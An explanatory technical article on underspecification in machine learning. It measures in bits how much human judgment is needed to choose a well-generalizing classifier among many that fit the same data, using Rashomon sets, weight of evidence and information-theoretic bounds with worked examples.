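# Choosing among classifiers that fit the same data: how many bits human judgment adds

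## Why training data leave many classifiers standing

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might label a photograph of a skin lesion "malignant" or "benign". In machine learning, an algorithm finds the sorting rule instead of a person writing it by hand. Engineers give the algorithm training data, which are examples labeled with the right answer, and it adjusts the classifier until the classifier's answers match the labels. The engineers also hold out some labeled examples that the algorithm never uses. A good score on these held-out data is evidence that the classifier generalizes, meaning that it succeeds on inputs outside the training set.

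Held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, which limits what a good score can establish. According to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), the held-out test amounts to a guarantee about average performance on future data from the training distribution, the population of inputs from which the training examples came. In deployment, when the classifier is used on real cases, the inputs often come from a different population, a difference called distribution shift. Deployment accuracy, the share of these inputs that the classifier answers correctly, can fall well below the held-out score.

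The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) described a skin-cancer dataset that combined pictures from a specialist cancer clinic with pictures from a general dermatology clinic. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic's pictures often included a ruler because clinicians measure tumors to track their growth. A classifier can score well on such data by responding to the ruler and the camera, but those cues are missing when a patient photographs a mole with a phone. "We have zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction," said Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University, who works on a tool for auditing medical datasets. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that tool, names AI's reliance on association as a major reason for its failures in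 deployment.

A feature is any property of the input that a classifier can use, such as the ruler. Papers such as *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguish core features, whose relation to the label stays the same from training to deployment, from spurious ones. Spurious features, or misleading features in plainer terms, track the label in the training data but not in deployment. Many datasets contain a few exceptions, such as a malignant lesion without a ruler beside it, which a learning algorithm can use to avoid the misleading feature. Avoiding it is harder when the dataset has no exceptions.

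*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an example that depends on a single pixel. A neural network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red. It could learn to answer according to the animal, or to do so only when the pixel is red and give the opposite answer when it is yellow. A network can represent the two rules about equally easily, and they agree on every training photograph but disagree on every photograph with a yellow pixel. Nobody seriously expects a real network to learn the second rule, but something other than the training photographs must rule it out. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty in 1946 with the invented color "grue". In an updated version, grue means green until January 1, 2030 and blue thereafter, so every emerald examined so far fits "grue"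 as well as it fits "green".

More photographs of the same kind would not help, because the perverse rule is as accurate on them as the sensible one. A classic theorem of learning theory guarantees that, given enough examples, any rule from a limited class that fits all of them will make few errors on further examples from the same distribution. The number of examples required grows with the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. The guarantee does not cover examples from other distributions.

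D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many classifiers with similar held-out performance. Underspecification matters when those classifiers behave differently in deployment, and they found that changing the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the training run, can be enough to produce such differences. They distinguish this from a structural conflict between training and deployment. For example, dermatologists sometimes draw in ink around a lesion they already suspect, and the ink may carry information that the picture of the skin does not. If it does, the highest-scoring classifier in training has to use the ink. (One classifier that had learned this association gave 40% more false positives on images with clinicians' markings, according to The Jerusalem Post.) Choosing among the top scorers cannot fix a defect they all share. Under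 underspecification, by contrast, a sound classifier may be in the candidate pool, the set of classifiers that fit the training data about equally well, and the difficulty is finding it.

### Bits, odds and weight of evidence

Finding a good classifier among those that fit the data means ruling out the others, and information theory measures this narrowing in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each bit cuts a set of possibilities in half, so three bits pick out one item from eight. If a share p of these classifiers is good enough, narrowing the set to that share takes log2(1/p) bits.

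Entropy is the average number of bits that an uncertain outcome carries. It is H = −Σ p log2 p, summed over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since most of its results are expected.

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Suppose a judge sees two classifiers, one good and one bad, in random order, and picks the good one three times in four. The judge's choice reduces the uncertainty about which is good from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, so it carries 0.19 bits. This is less than a fifth of the information a perfect judge would provide, even though the judge's accuracy is halfway between guessing and certainty.

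Mutual information is an average over everything a judge might decide. Odds are more convenient for describing how a single finding affects the probability of a single claim. A claim with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 1/5 gives odds of 1/4.

In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015, a modern typeset edition), Alan Turing explained to wartime codebreakers how evidence changes odds. Under his "factor principle", the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by a factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Turing gave the example of a man who died in bed, using figures he admitted were probably wrong. One man in five dies of heart failure. Two thirds of men who die of heart failure die in bed, against a quarter of men who die of other causes. The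 factor is therefore (2/3)/(1/4) = 8/3, which raises the odds of heart failure from 1/4 to 2/3, or the probability from 20% to 40%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In a later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, calls the logarithm of the factor the weight of evidence. The initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence equals the final log-odds. In base 2, evidence that doubles the odds weighs one bit. Good gives the example of a loaded die that shows a six one third of the time, where a fair die shows it one sixth of the time. Each six adds one bit to the case that the die is loaded. Each other result multiplies the odds by 4/5, which subtracts 0.32 bits.

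Turing had two more facts about the dead man. His father died of heart failure, which gives a factor of 12/5, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which gives a factor of 10. The three factors multiply to 64, or six bits, and move the odds from 1/4 to 16. Adding weights this way is correct only when the pieces of evidence are independent, both among the men who died of heart failure and among those who did not. If ground-floor bedrooms were common among men who die in bed whatever the cause, the sum would count part of the same evidence twice.

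### The ten-feature pool

In an invented example, each skin-lesion classifier in a pool uses one reliable core feature, such as the lesion's texture, and some subset of ten other features. All ten match the label on every training and held-out photograph. A classifier can use or ignore each of the ten, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 candidates, and they give identical answers on every labeled example available.

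In deployment, four of the ten features stay reliable, perhaps including the irregularity of the lesion's border. The other six, such as the ruler, are misleading. The person choosing a classifier does not know which features are reliable. A candidate's deployment accuracy is 92% minus 4 percentage points for each misleading feature it uses.

| Misleading features used | Number of candidates | Deployment accuracy |
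|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 92% |
| 1 | 96 | 88% |
| 2 | 240 | 84% |
| 3 | 320 | 80% |
| 4 | 240 | 76% |
| 5 | 96 | 72% |
| 6 | 16 | 68% |

Sixteen candidates are good, meaning they use none of the six misleading features. There are 16 because each of the four reliable features can be in or out, which gives 2^4 combinations. A candidate drawn at random has a 1 in 64 chance of being good and an expected accuracy of 80%, the mean of the pool. Selecting a good candidate therefore takes log2(64) = 6 bits. Specifying one exact candidate would take ten bits, but the other four would determine only which reliable features it uses, which doesn't affect accuracy in this pool.

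By Turing's rule, the training data provide no evidence for choosing a good candidate over a bad one. Both match the label of any given training example with probability 1, so the factor is 1 and the weight of evidence is log2(1) = 0 bits. A million more examples from the same distribution would also add 0 bits.

Six bits of evidence in favor of a candidate do not make it a safe choice. If a check passes every good candidate and one bad candidate in 64, a pass provides six bits of evidence. But the pool contains 1,008 bad candidates, so about 16 of them pass alongside the 16 good ones, and a candidate that passes has only about a one-half chance of being good. Correct answers to the right six questions (does this candidate use the ruler, does it use the camera's image quality, and so on) also provide six bits, but they would leave only the 16 good candidates. A check that sometimes passes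 bad candidates therefore has to provide more than six bits of evidence before anyone can rely on a pass.

In real pools, features overlap, some do far more harm than others, and the candidates seldom agree on every training example. The 4-point penalty is assumed rather than measured.

### Classifiers and people with identical behavior

The smallest version of the problem has two classifiers, and Marks (2024) posed it in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* as a test for methods that examine the inner workings of neural networks. The test starts with a task stated in ordinary language, such as classifying statements as true or false. One classifier performs that task, at least approximately, and the other performs a different task that may be closely related. The two always agree on a restricted set of inputs, called the ambiguous set. The problem is to identify which classifier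 is more accurate on the full task.

The versions differ in what the investigator may use. In the hard version, the investigator has no classification data from outside the ambiguous set, and so no examples of the task on which the classifiers disagree. The investigator can still study what happens inside each classifier as it processes ambiguous inputs, and can use general unlabeled data such as ordinary text. The relaxed version adds unlabeled disputed inputs, which are inputs on which the classifiers give different answers. Marks rules out labels for disputed inputs in both versions because they would make the problem trivial.

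This restriction is more realistic where people cannot check the answer themselves than in medicine, where somebody can usually do a biopsy. In one of Marks's examples, one classifier reports whether a statement is true and another reports whether a smart human would think it true. The two agree on easy statements, and nobody has trustworthy labels for hard ones. In another example, one classifier tracks whether a diamond is still in a vault and the other tracks whether it appears on the vault's camera. Their answers differ only after somebody has tampered with the camera. Marks also offered a solution to a simple case, which is to find and remove the features that are irrelevant to the task.

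If both classifiers are equally likely to be the right one, choosing between them takes one bit of information. In the hard version, that bit has to come from inspecting the classifiers' internals or from the investigator's prior beliefs about what such classifiers tend to learn. For the ten-feature pool, this means the investigator is allowed to inspect the internals of a candidate while it processes the clinics' old photographs. The relaxed version adds phone pictures without a ruler, but not their diagnoses.

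Stuart Armstrong, who studies how a machine could learn what people want, found the same gap in explanations of human behavior. In his toy example, a bidder at an auction hears a random number, either 60 or 0, before making an offer for chocolate. After hearing 60, the bidder offers €50 for milk chocolate and €40 for dark. After hearing 0, the offers are €30 and €20. Several explanations fit these offers. The most obvious is that the bidder values milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, and that the random number shifts each offer by €10 through a bias called anchoring. Another is that the bidder enjoys naming prices close to a number just heard, in which case the €10 reflects a preference rather than an error. The bidder may even prefer dark chocolate. The auctioneer describes the milk chocolate as "sweet" and the dark as "sour", and if "sweet" raises an offer by €10 and "sour" lowers it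 by €10, someone who prefers dark chocolate could make the same offers. The effect of the words could also be either a bias or a real enjoyment.

That makes two explanations in which the bidder prefers milk chocolate and four in which the bidder prefers dark. All six predict the same bid in every round, so a thousand more rounds of the auction would not help to choose among them. If they are equally likely to begin with, choosing one takes log2(6), or about 2.6, bits of information.

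Armstrong argues that a new experiment, such as letting the bidder choose the number, can show whether the bidder is guarding against a bias or seeking a pleasure only if the observer already assumes a good deal about people, for example that they want money and may try to correct a bias they know about. Those assumptions supply the missing bits. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong argue that when nobody knows how rational an agent is, observing its policy, meaning what it would do in every situation, cannot resolve the ambiguity. Classifiers are a more hopeful case, because two candidates that differ in deployment accuracy must give different answers to some input, and a person who finds such an input and knows the right answer has evidence that the training data lacked.

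Choosing a classifier therefore takes log2(1/p) bits, which comes to six for the ten-feature pool. These bits can come from a prior, meaning beliefs written down before anyone looks at the data; from people who inspect the candidates; from tests on disputed inputs; and from causal checks, in which an experimenter changes one feature and observes whether the answer changes. Some bits are lost if the same test data are used both to choose a candidate and to score it, because the score then overstates the candidate's true accuracy. The formulas for each of these quantities are established results in statistics and information theory. No published work has combined them all, so any total requires new calculations using figures from studies designed to measure other things.

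## Measuring the pool of candidates

The number of bits needed depends on p, the share of candidates that are good enough. In the ten-feature pool, p is 1 in 64 by construction, but to find p for real classifiers, somebody has to produce the candidates and measure them.

Calculating a share also requires a rule for how much each candidate counts. Two people who agree on which classifiers fit the data can still get different values of p if one counts every classifier once and the other weights each by how often training produces it. Methods of building a pool differ in this rule as well as in the resources they need.

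### Four ways to build a pool

The simplest method is to retrain with the same data and settings but a different random seed. Each run gives a candidate that the real procedure could have returned, and common outcomes turn up more often than rare ones, so reseeding is the natural choice for someone about to deploy a trained network. But it misses classifiers that the procedure rarely produces. If the ruler in the skin-lesion pictures is very easy to learn, all of a thousand runs may give classifiers that use it, even though the same network could represent one that doesn't. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues treat reseeding as a conservative indicator of underspecification.

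Enumeration lists all the models in a class that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. It is feasible only for discrete classes, such as small decision trees. It also counts every model equally, even those a learning algorithm is unlikely to return.

A third method draws a network's parameters at random and keeps the draws that fit the training data. Almost no draw fits, so the naive version can take exponential time. In *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020) used a sampler that moves only among weights that fit. They applied it to linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, but found it impractical for models that approximate full neural networks. Random sampling also doesn't account for the training algorithm's bias toward some solutions, which matters a great deal.

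Engineers can also train a second classifier to match the labeled examples but differ from the first on unlabeled inputs. This can turn up candidates that random methods would almost never find, along with inputs on which the candidates disagree. A pool built this way can prove that a better or worse candidate exists, but it can't be used to estimate p, because the search finds extreme candidates without showing how common they are.

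### Equal on held-out data, unequal under stress

D'Amour and colleagues applied reseeding to image classifiers of the kind companies deploy. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, changing only the seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger model. These copies all started from the same network, already trained on a separate set of about 300 million images, and differed only in the final round of training on ImageNet.

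They then ran stress tests, evaluations on inputs chosen to probe a particular behavior. One set of tests used corrupted versions of the ordinary held-out photographs, such as pixelated ones. Another used ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy of each group, with the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

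| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The averages fall because of distribution shift. Underspecification shows in the standard deviations, which among the ResNet-50s are about 22 times as large for pixelated photographs as for ordinary ones. The correlation between the copies' held-out accuracy and their accuracy on the corrupted photographs was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Held-out accuracy was somewhat more predictive of accuracy on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.47 for BiT. On average, two ResNet-50s gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51%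 of those in ObjectNet.

The same pattern appeared in a much simpler model, a linear one that predicts eye pressure from genetic variants. The team built 1,000 versions by choosing different representatives from clusters of nearly interchangeable variants. All did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Their errors varied far more on participants from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between the versions' scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

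The team trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each version 20 separate times. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on identifying which person a pronoun refers to. The correlation between each model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

The medical-imaging evidence is more limited because it comes from only ten models per task. The retinal-photograph classifiers differed from one another more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test (p = 0.007). The skin-condition classifiers seemed to vary more on two of the skin types, but sampling noise could explain the variation for one of them.

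These stress tests are all proxies for deployment conditions. A spread of 2.4 points on heavily pixelated photographs matters to a user only if their own photographs are similarly pixelated.

### Counting a Rashomon set

Statisticians knew about this multiplicity long before these experiments. Leo Breiman reported in 2001 that retraining a small neural network 100 times had produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error (recounted in Hsu and du Pin Calmon, 2022, *Rashomon Capacity*). He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime.

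A Rashomon set makes the idea exact. For a class of models F, a loss L and a tolerance ε, it is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε },

where L* is the lowest loss that any model in F achieves. The tolerance is the analyst's choice, and raising it can only add models.

Decision trees, which classify an input by asking a sequence of yes-or-no questions, are the best-studied case because their number is finite. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10^18 trees for only 20 yes-or-no features and at most four questions in a row. It also cites an estimate that even large Rashomon sets, which allow five percentage points of extra error, hold about 10^-37 or 10^-38 percent of all the trees in the class. Narrowing the class to such a set takes roughly 130 bits, which the training data supply. Finding a good candidate inside the set takes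 additional bits.

Exact methods for listing the set need time and memory that can grow exponentially with the number of features. Heile and colleagues' PRAXIS algorithm avoids much of this work by estimating early whether a partial tree is worth finishing. For each possible question, it splits the data by the answer and uses a fast approximate method to complete the tree on both sides. If the completed tree's loss (here its errors plus a penalty for each leaf, or endpoint) exceeds the permitted limit, PRAXIS drops that question. Otherwise it explores both sides, and when it finds a better subtree on one side, it relaxes the limit on the other. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of trees in the set.

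On a customer-churn dataset with 472 features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and 279 megabytes of memory, while the exact method SORTeD took about 34 hours and 22 gigabytes. On a physics dataset with 11 million rows, PRAXIS finished in 40 minutes, and none of the three rival methods finished within 90 hours and 200 gigabytes. When an exact method could produce the full list of candidates, PRAXIS found at least 98% of them on average. Its coverage on the largest problems is unknown because there is no full list to compare with.

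With a complete list of the trees and labeled deployment data, a program can score every tree and find p by counting. But the number of trees overstates how much they differ. Two trees that apply the same tests in a different order can give identical outputs for every input, in which case choosing between them doesn't improve the result.

### Why a larger set need not disagree more

A common measure of variety is ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least two models in the set give different answers. It counts a narrow difference the same as a wide one. If one model gives a loan applicant a 51% chance of repaying and another gives 49%, a 50% cutoff produces opposite decisions.

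Hsu and du Pin Calmon proposed a measure that takes account of the size of the difference. Fix one input x, and suppose somebody picks a model h from the Rashomon set at random, then draws a class label using the probabilities that h assigns to x. The label carries some information about which model produced it. Information theorists would call this arrangement a channel, with the choice of model going in and the label coming out. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that any weighting of the models can achieve:

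C(x) = max over P of min over q of Σ P(h) D(h(x) ‖ q).

Here P is the weighting and q is a single compromise set of class probabilities. D(a ‖ b) = Σ a log2(a/b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far the probabilities a are from the probabilities b. Rashomon capacity is 2^C(x). It ranges from 1, when all models give the same probabilities, to the number of classes, when every class has some model that assigns it probability 1.

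For the two loan models, C is about 0.0003 bits and the Rashomon capacity is barely above 1. If they gave 90% and 10% instead, C would be 0.53 bits and the capacity 1.44. Under ambiguity, each case counts as one full conflict.

Hsu and du Pin Calmon also proved that, with c classes, at most c models account for the whole capacity at a given input, however large the set is. With two classes, these are the models with the highest and lowest scores, so adding models whose scores fall between them leaves the capacity unchanged.

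Experiments on training randomness show a similar separation between size and disagreement. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets. They varied only the initial weights in some pools, and in others only the order of the training examples or only the pattern of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They then counted the networks in each pool that were within a tolerance of the best one.

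On the three tabular datasets, changing the data order or the dropout pattern usually left more networks within the tolerance than changing the initial weights did, but those networks disagreed less with one another. (Adding models to a single pool can never lower ambiguity, so this pattern can appear only between pools.) The differences were weaker on the two image datasets, though disagreement could still be large, with ambiguity reaching about 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Someone who reseeds only the data order may therefore get a large pool of near-duplicates and underestimate how much acceptable networks can disagree.

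Models with very different coefficients can also make similar predictions. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a person will reoffend. They built simple scoring models using data from more than 17,500 releases. They then searched the models within one percentage point of the best training loss for ones with similar error rates across demographic groups. They found 78 models, whose coefficients varied widely, but two picked at random agreed on 91% of the people released in the test year, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%.

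They compared this with a worst case. If K models err on a share L of cases on average, with μ = KL and δ the fractional part of μ, the average agreement between two models is at least

1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2].

Agreement is lowest when the errors are spread evenly over the cases. For 78 models with an average error of 35%, about the same as the models the search started from, the formula gives a minimum agreement of 54%. The observed agreement of 91% means that the models mostly made the same mistakes, and choosing among them could not correct those. It also limits the possible gain, since two models that agree on 91% of cases can't differ by more than 9 points in accuracy. However, the pool may be unusually uniform. The researchers required every risk factor to raise the score or leave it unchanged, and they suggest that this requirement and the search for similar error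 rates may have excluded models that disagree more.

### When errors cluster around one value

Ambiguity and capacity describe how candidates differ from one another, but finding p requires the distribution of their errors. Theisen and colleagues measured this distribution for linear classifiers that fit every training example. They defined R(e) as the share of these classifiers whose test error is at most e, counting every direction of the weight vector equally. They estimated R(e) from 10,000 sampled classifiers and 5,000 test images.

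With 350 training images of handwritten zeros and ones, nearly all of the classifiers that fit the training data perfectly had a test accuracy of at least 95%. If 95% is good enough, p is close to 1 and choosing one takes almost no bits. On a harder task, telling shirts from pants, about 60% of the perfectly fitting classifiers reached 95% and nearly all reached 92%. Choosing one that reaches 95% on this task takes log2(1/0.6), or about 0.74 bits.

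Some classifiers fit every original training example but got almost every test image wrong. Theisen and colleagues found them by adding mislabeled examples to the training set. Such classifiers are so rare that they don't appear in a random sample. In simulations with more weights to set, the errors clustered more tightly around a single typical value, and the team conjectured that this happens generally.

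In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) proved the conjecture for two standard models of data, when training examples are few relative to the number of dimensions. (An interpolator is a classifier that fits every training example.) But they disputed that good interpolators are abundant. They found that the earlier theoretical argument relied on an assumption that holds only if the two classes move further apart as dimensions are added. When the separation stays fixed, the typical interpolator is mediocre and good ones are exceedingly rare.

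In their result, the share of interpolators in d dimensions that reach some better-than-typical performance shrinks roughly as e^(−rd), where r is a positive number that depends on the performance. Finding one therefore takes about rd/ln 2 bits, which grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. If r were 0.01, finding such a classifier in 3,000 dimensions would take 43 bits, or about nine trillion random draws.

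Yet ordinary training routinely finds better classifiers. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, Chen and El Alaoui found that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the loss, beat the typical interpolator at every sample size they tried. The algorithm's built-in preferences narrow the pool in a way that would otherwise require a great many bits. For someone choosing among trained classifiers, the relevant p is therefore the share of good ones among those the training procedure returns. A p from uniform sampling would greatly overstate how many bits the person has to contribute.

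Both studies concern test data from the same source as the training data. Errors can cluster there and still spread out in deployment, as the ResNet-50s did. If deployment accuracy also clusters, selection has little to work with. Suppose the accuracies of the ResNet-50s follow a bell curve. A copy one point better than average then costs about 1.6 bits on pixelated photographs, where the standard deviation is 2.4 points, and about 11 bits on the brightness test, where it is 0.3. In the second case it would make more sense to change the training procedure than to choose among its products. (How much accuracy each bit buys is the subject of the next section.)

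### Estimating p and the spread from a sample

Estimating p requires a definition of a good candidate, for example one with a deployment accuracy of at least 90%. The evaluator trains M candidates, varying the initial weights and the order of the data, and discards any whose held-out score falls outside the tolerance. The evaluator then scores the remaining candidates on m labeled inputs from deployment, or from the closest available stress test. If k of M candidates are good, the estimate of p is k/M, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/M).

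We can use unlabeled deployment inputs to bound accuracy, but not to determine p. If two candidates disagree on a share d of inputs, at most one is right on each of those inputs, so their average accuracy is at most 1 − d/2. This bound can be loose. For the ResNet-50s on ObjectNet, it is 75%, but their actual accuracy was 26%.

The spread needs a correction, because scores on a finite test vary even among equally good candidates. When all candidates take the same test, the variance of their true accuracies is approximately

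σ² ≈ S² − D/(2m),

where S² is the variance of their scores and D is the average share of inputs that exactly one of two candidates gets right. For the ResNet-50s on the 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, D is at most 0.16, so noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.13 points. The observed value was 0.11, which leaves no sign of a real difference. On pixelated photographs noise accounts for at most 0.2 of the 2.4 points.

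Noise also distorts p. In the ten-feature pool, 16 candidates have a true accuracy of 92% and 96 have 88%. Suppose somebody scores all 1,024 on 400 labeled deployment pictures and counts those scoring at least 90% as good. About 15 of the 16 candidates at 92% would pass, along with about 12 of the others. The estimate of p would be 27/1,024 instead of 16/1,024, and the bits needed would appear to be 5.2 instead of 6.

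The number of candidates matters even more when good ones are rare. Apicella and colleagues resampled their pools to see how much the share of networks within the tolerance varied. The median standard deviation of that share fell from 9.7 percentage points with 10 networks to 3.2 with 100. An error of 3.2 points is adequate for a share near one half but too large for a share near 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. If 1 of 50 sampled candidates is good, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from 0.05% to 10.6%, so the number of bits needed could be anywhere from 3.2 to 10.9.

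A sample often contains no good candidate. A sample of 50 from the ten-feature pool has a 46% chance of containing none, and 191 draws are needed for a 95% chance of at least one. After M draws with no good candidate, the 95% upper limit on p, the probability that a draw is good, is 1 − 0.05^(1/M), or roughly 3/M. Fifty failures give a limit of 5.8%, so the choice needs at least 4.1 bits. A thousand failures raise the minimum to 8.4 bits. No number of failures sets a maximum on the bits needed, because p may be zero.

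A single estimate then requires an assumption about p before sampling. If every value of p was equally likely beforehand, the average value after M failures is 1/(M + 2), which gives 5.7 bits for 50 candidates. Another standard assumption, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on extreme values and gives 6.7 bits, so the choice of assumption alone changes the estimate by about one bit.

Another method is to fit a curve to the spread of accuracies in the sample and extend it to the target. The ten-feature pool has a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 4.9 points. A bell curve with those values gives 7.1 bits for finding a 92% candidate, fairly close to the true 6. The same curve gives 10.8 bits for a 96% candidate, but the pool contains none, so no number of bits would find one.

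## What a bit is worth in accuracy and in labeled examples

Finding a good candidate in the ten-feature pool takes six bits, but a person inspecting the candidates might supply only one or two. Those bits still raise the expected accuracy of the chosen classifier. A theorem from statistics limits the increase, and a separate calculation gives the number of labeled examples that would help as much.

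### From bits to accuracy

Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved the theorem while studying analysts who search a dataset for interesting results. Suppose there are m uncertain quantities A_1, ..., A_m with expected values μ_1, ..., μ_m, and somebody selects one of them, number T. Then

E[A_T − μ_T] ≤ σ √(2 I(T; A)).

The left side is the average excess of the selected quantity over its own expected value. On the right, I(T; A) is the mutual information between the choice and the quantities, measured in nats (one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats). The number σ describes the spread of each quantity, which must be σ-sub-Gaussian, meaning that E[e^(λ(A_i − μ_i))] ≤ e^(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ. A bell curve with standard deviation σ meets this condition with equality, so roughly, extreme values must be no more common than under that bell curve.

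The proof compares the distribution of each quantity before the choice with its distribution in the cases where the chooser selects it. Mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the "after" and "before" distributions of the whole collection. It is at least as large as the average divergence for the selected quantity alone. By a standard inequality, the divergence D(P ‖ Q) is at least E_P[X] − ln E_Q[e^X] for any variable X. Setting X = λ(A_i − μ_i) and using the sub-Gaussian condition gives

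D ≥ λΔ_i − λ²σ²/2,

where Δ_i is the average excess of quantity i when the chooser selects it. The right side is largest at λ = Δ_i/σ², where it equals Δ_i²/(2σ²). The mutual information is therefore at least the average of Δ² divided by 2σ². Since the average of a square is never less than the square of the average, rearranging gives the theorem.

Russo and Zou mainly studied noisy estimates, for which the excess is an error. In a supplement, they also applied the theorem to true values, the payoffs of the actions available to a decision-maker who is uncertain about the world. Deployment accuracy is such a value. They did not consider choosing among trained classifiers, so the figures below are a new calculation from their theorem.

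Let A_i be the true deployment accuracy of candidate i. If the chooser starts with no reason to prefer one candidate to another, each A_i has the pool's mean as its expected value and the pool's spread as its σ. With b bits of information, the chosen candidate's expected accuracy can exceed the pool's mean by at most σ√(2b ln 2), or about 1.18σ√b.

Accuracy in the ten-feature pool has a standard deviation of √24, or 4.9 points. That number also satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition, because a candidate's accuracy is the sum of six independent effects, one for each misleading feature. One bit can therefore raise the expected accuracy by at most 5.8 points, from 80% to 85.8%.

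How much of this a chooser achieves depends on what the bit is about. Someone who learns that the ruler is misleading can discard the 512 candidates that use it. The remaining candidates use 2.5 misleading features on average instead of 3, so the gain is 2 points. Someone who could identify the better half of the pool would keep the 352 candidates with at most two misleading features and 160 of the 320 with three. The average gain would be (16×12 + 96×8 + 240×4 + 160×0)/512, or 3.75 points.

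A softer choice, which makes better options more likely without ruling any out, does better still. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies the same inequality to language models, where the options are possible answers and the payoff is a score called the reward. If the reward has sub-Gaussian tails, no algorithm can exceed the limit. The best rule for a fixed amount of information multiplies each option's original probability by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β depends on that amount. In the ten-feature pool, one bit is enough for a rule in which each misleading feature multiplies a candidate's chance of selection by 0.36. The selected candidate then avoids each of the six misleading features 74% of the time, and the average gain is 5.7 points, almost the theoretical maximum.

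The table compares these uses of information. All the figures are average gains in percentage points over the pool's mean of 80%.

| Bits | Limit from the theorem | Best possible rule | Keep only the top of the pool | Rule out one misleading feature per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 3.75 | 2 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 12.9 | 11.4 | 10 | 10 |
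| 6 | 14.1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

One bit improves accuracy nearly three times as much when it is spread over six misleading features as when it settles one of them for certain. Settling one feature takes a whole bit, while six opinions, one about each feature and each right three times in four, provide only 1.1 bits in total and raise accuracy by 6 points.

*Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) describes Stratonovich's related distinction between two types of value of information. The "Shannon type" is the highest expected payoff from any rule, including a random one, whose mutual information stays within a limit. The "Hartley type" allows only fixed rules with a limited number of different outputs. A fixed rule that meets the Hartley limit also meets the Shannon limit, so it can at most match the best rule that the Shannon type allows.

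### Where the limit is loose

A choice can carry a lot of information about a pool without any gain in accuracy. In an example based on Russo and Zou's, someone looks up the accuracy of candidate 1 and uses it to decide which of the other candidates to take. The choice carries information about candidate 1 but none about the candidate selected. The first step of the proof discards this information, because it keeps only the divergence for the selected quantity.

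Comparing two candidates also wastes information, but less of it. Suppose a perfect judge sees two random members of the ten-feature pool and takes the better one. The verdict carries at most one bit, which limits the gain to 5.8 points, but the average gain is only 2.7. Mroueh proved that keeping the best of n random options changes the distribution of the winner by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. For two options that is 0.28 bits, which limits the gain to 3.0 points, much closer to the actual gain. The rest of the bit concerns the loser and how the two candidates compare.

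At the other extreme, the limit is nearly exact when someone picks the largest of many independent, normally distributed quantities, and it gets closer to exact as their number grows.

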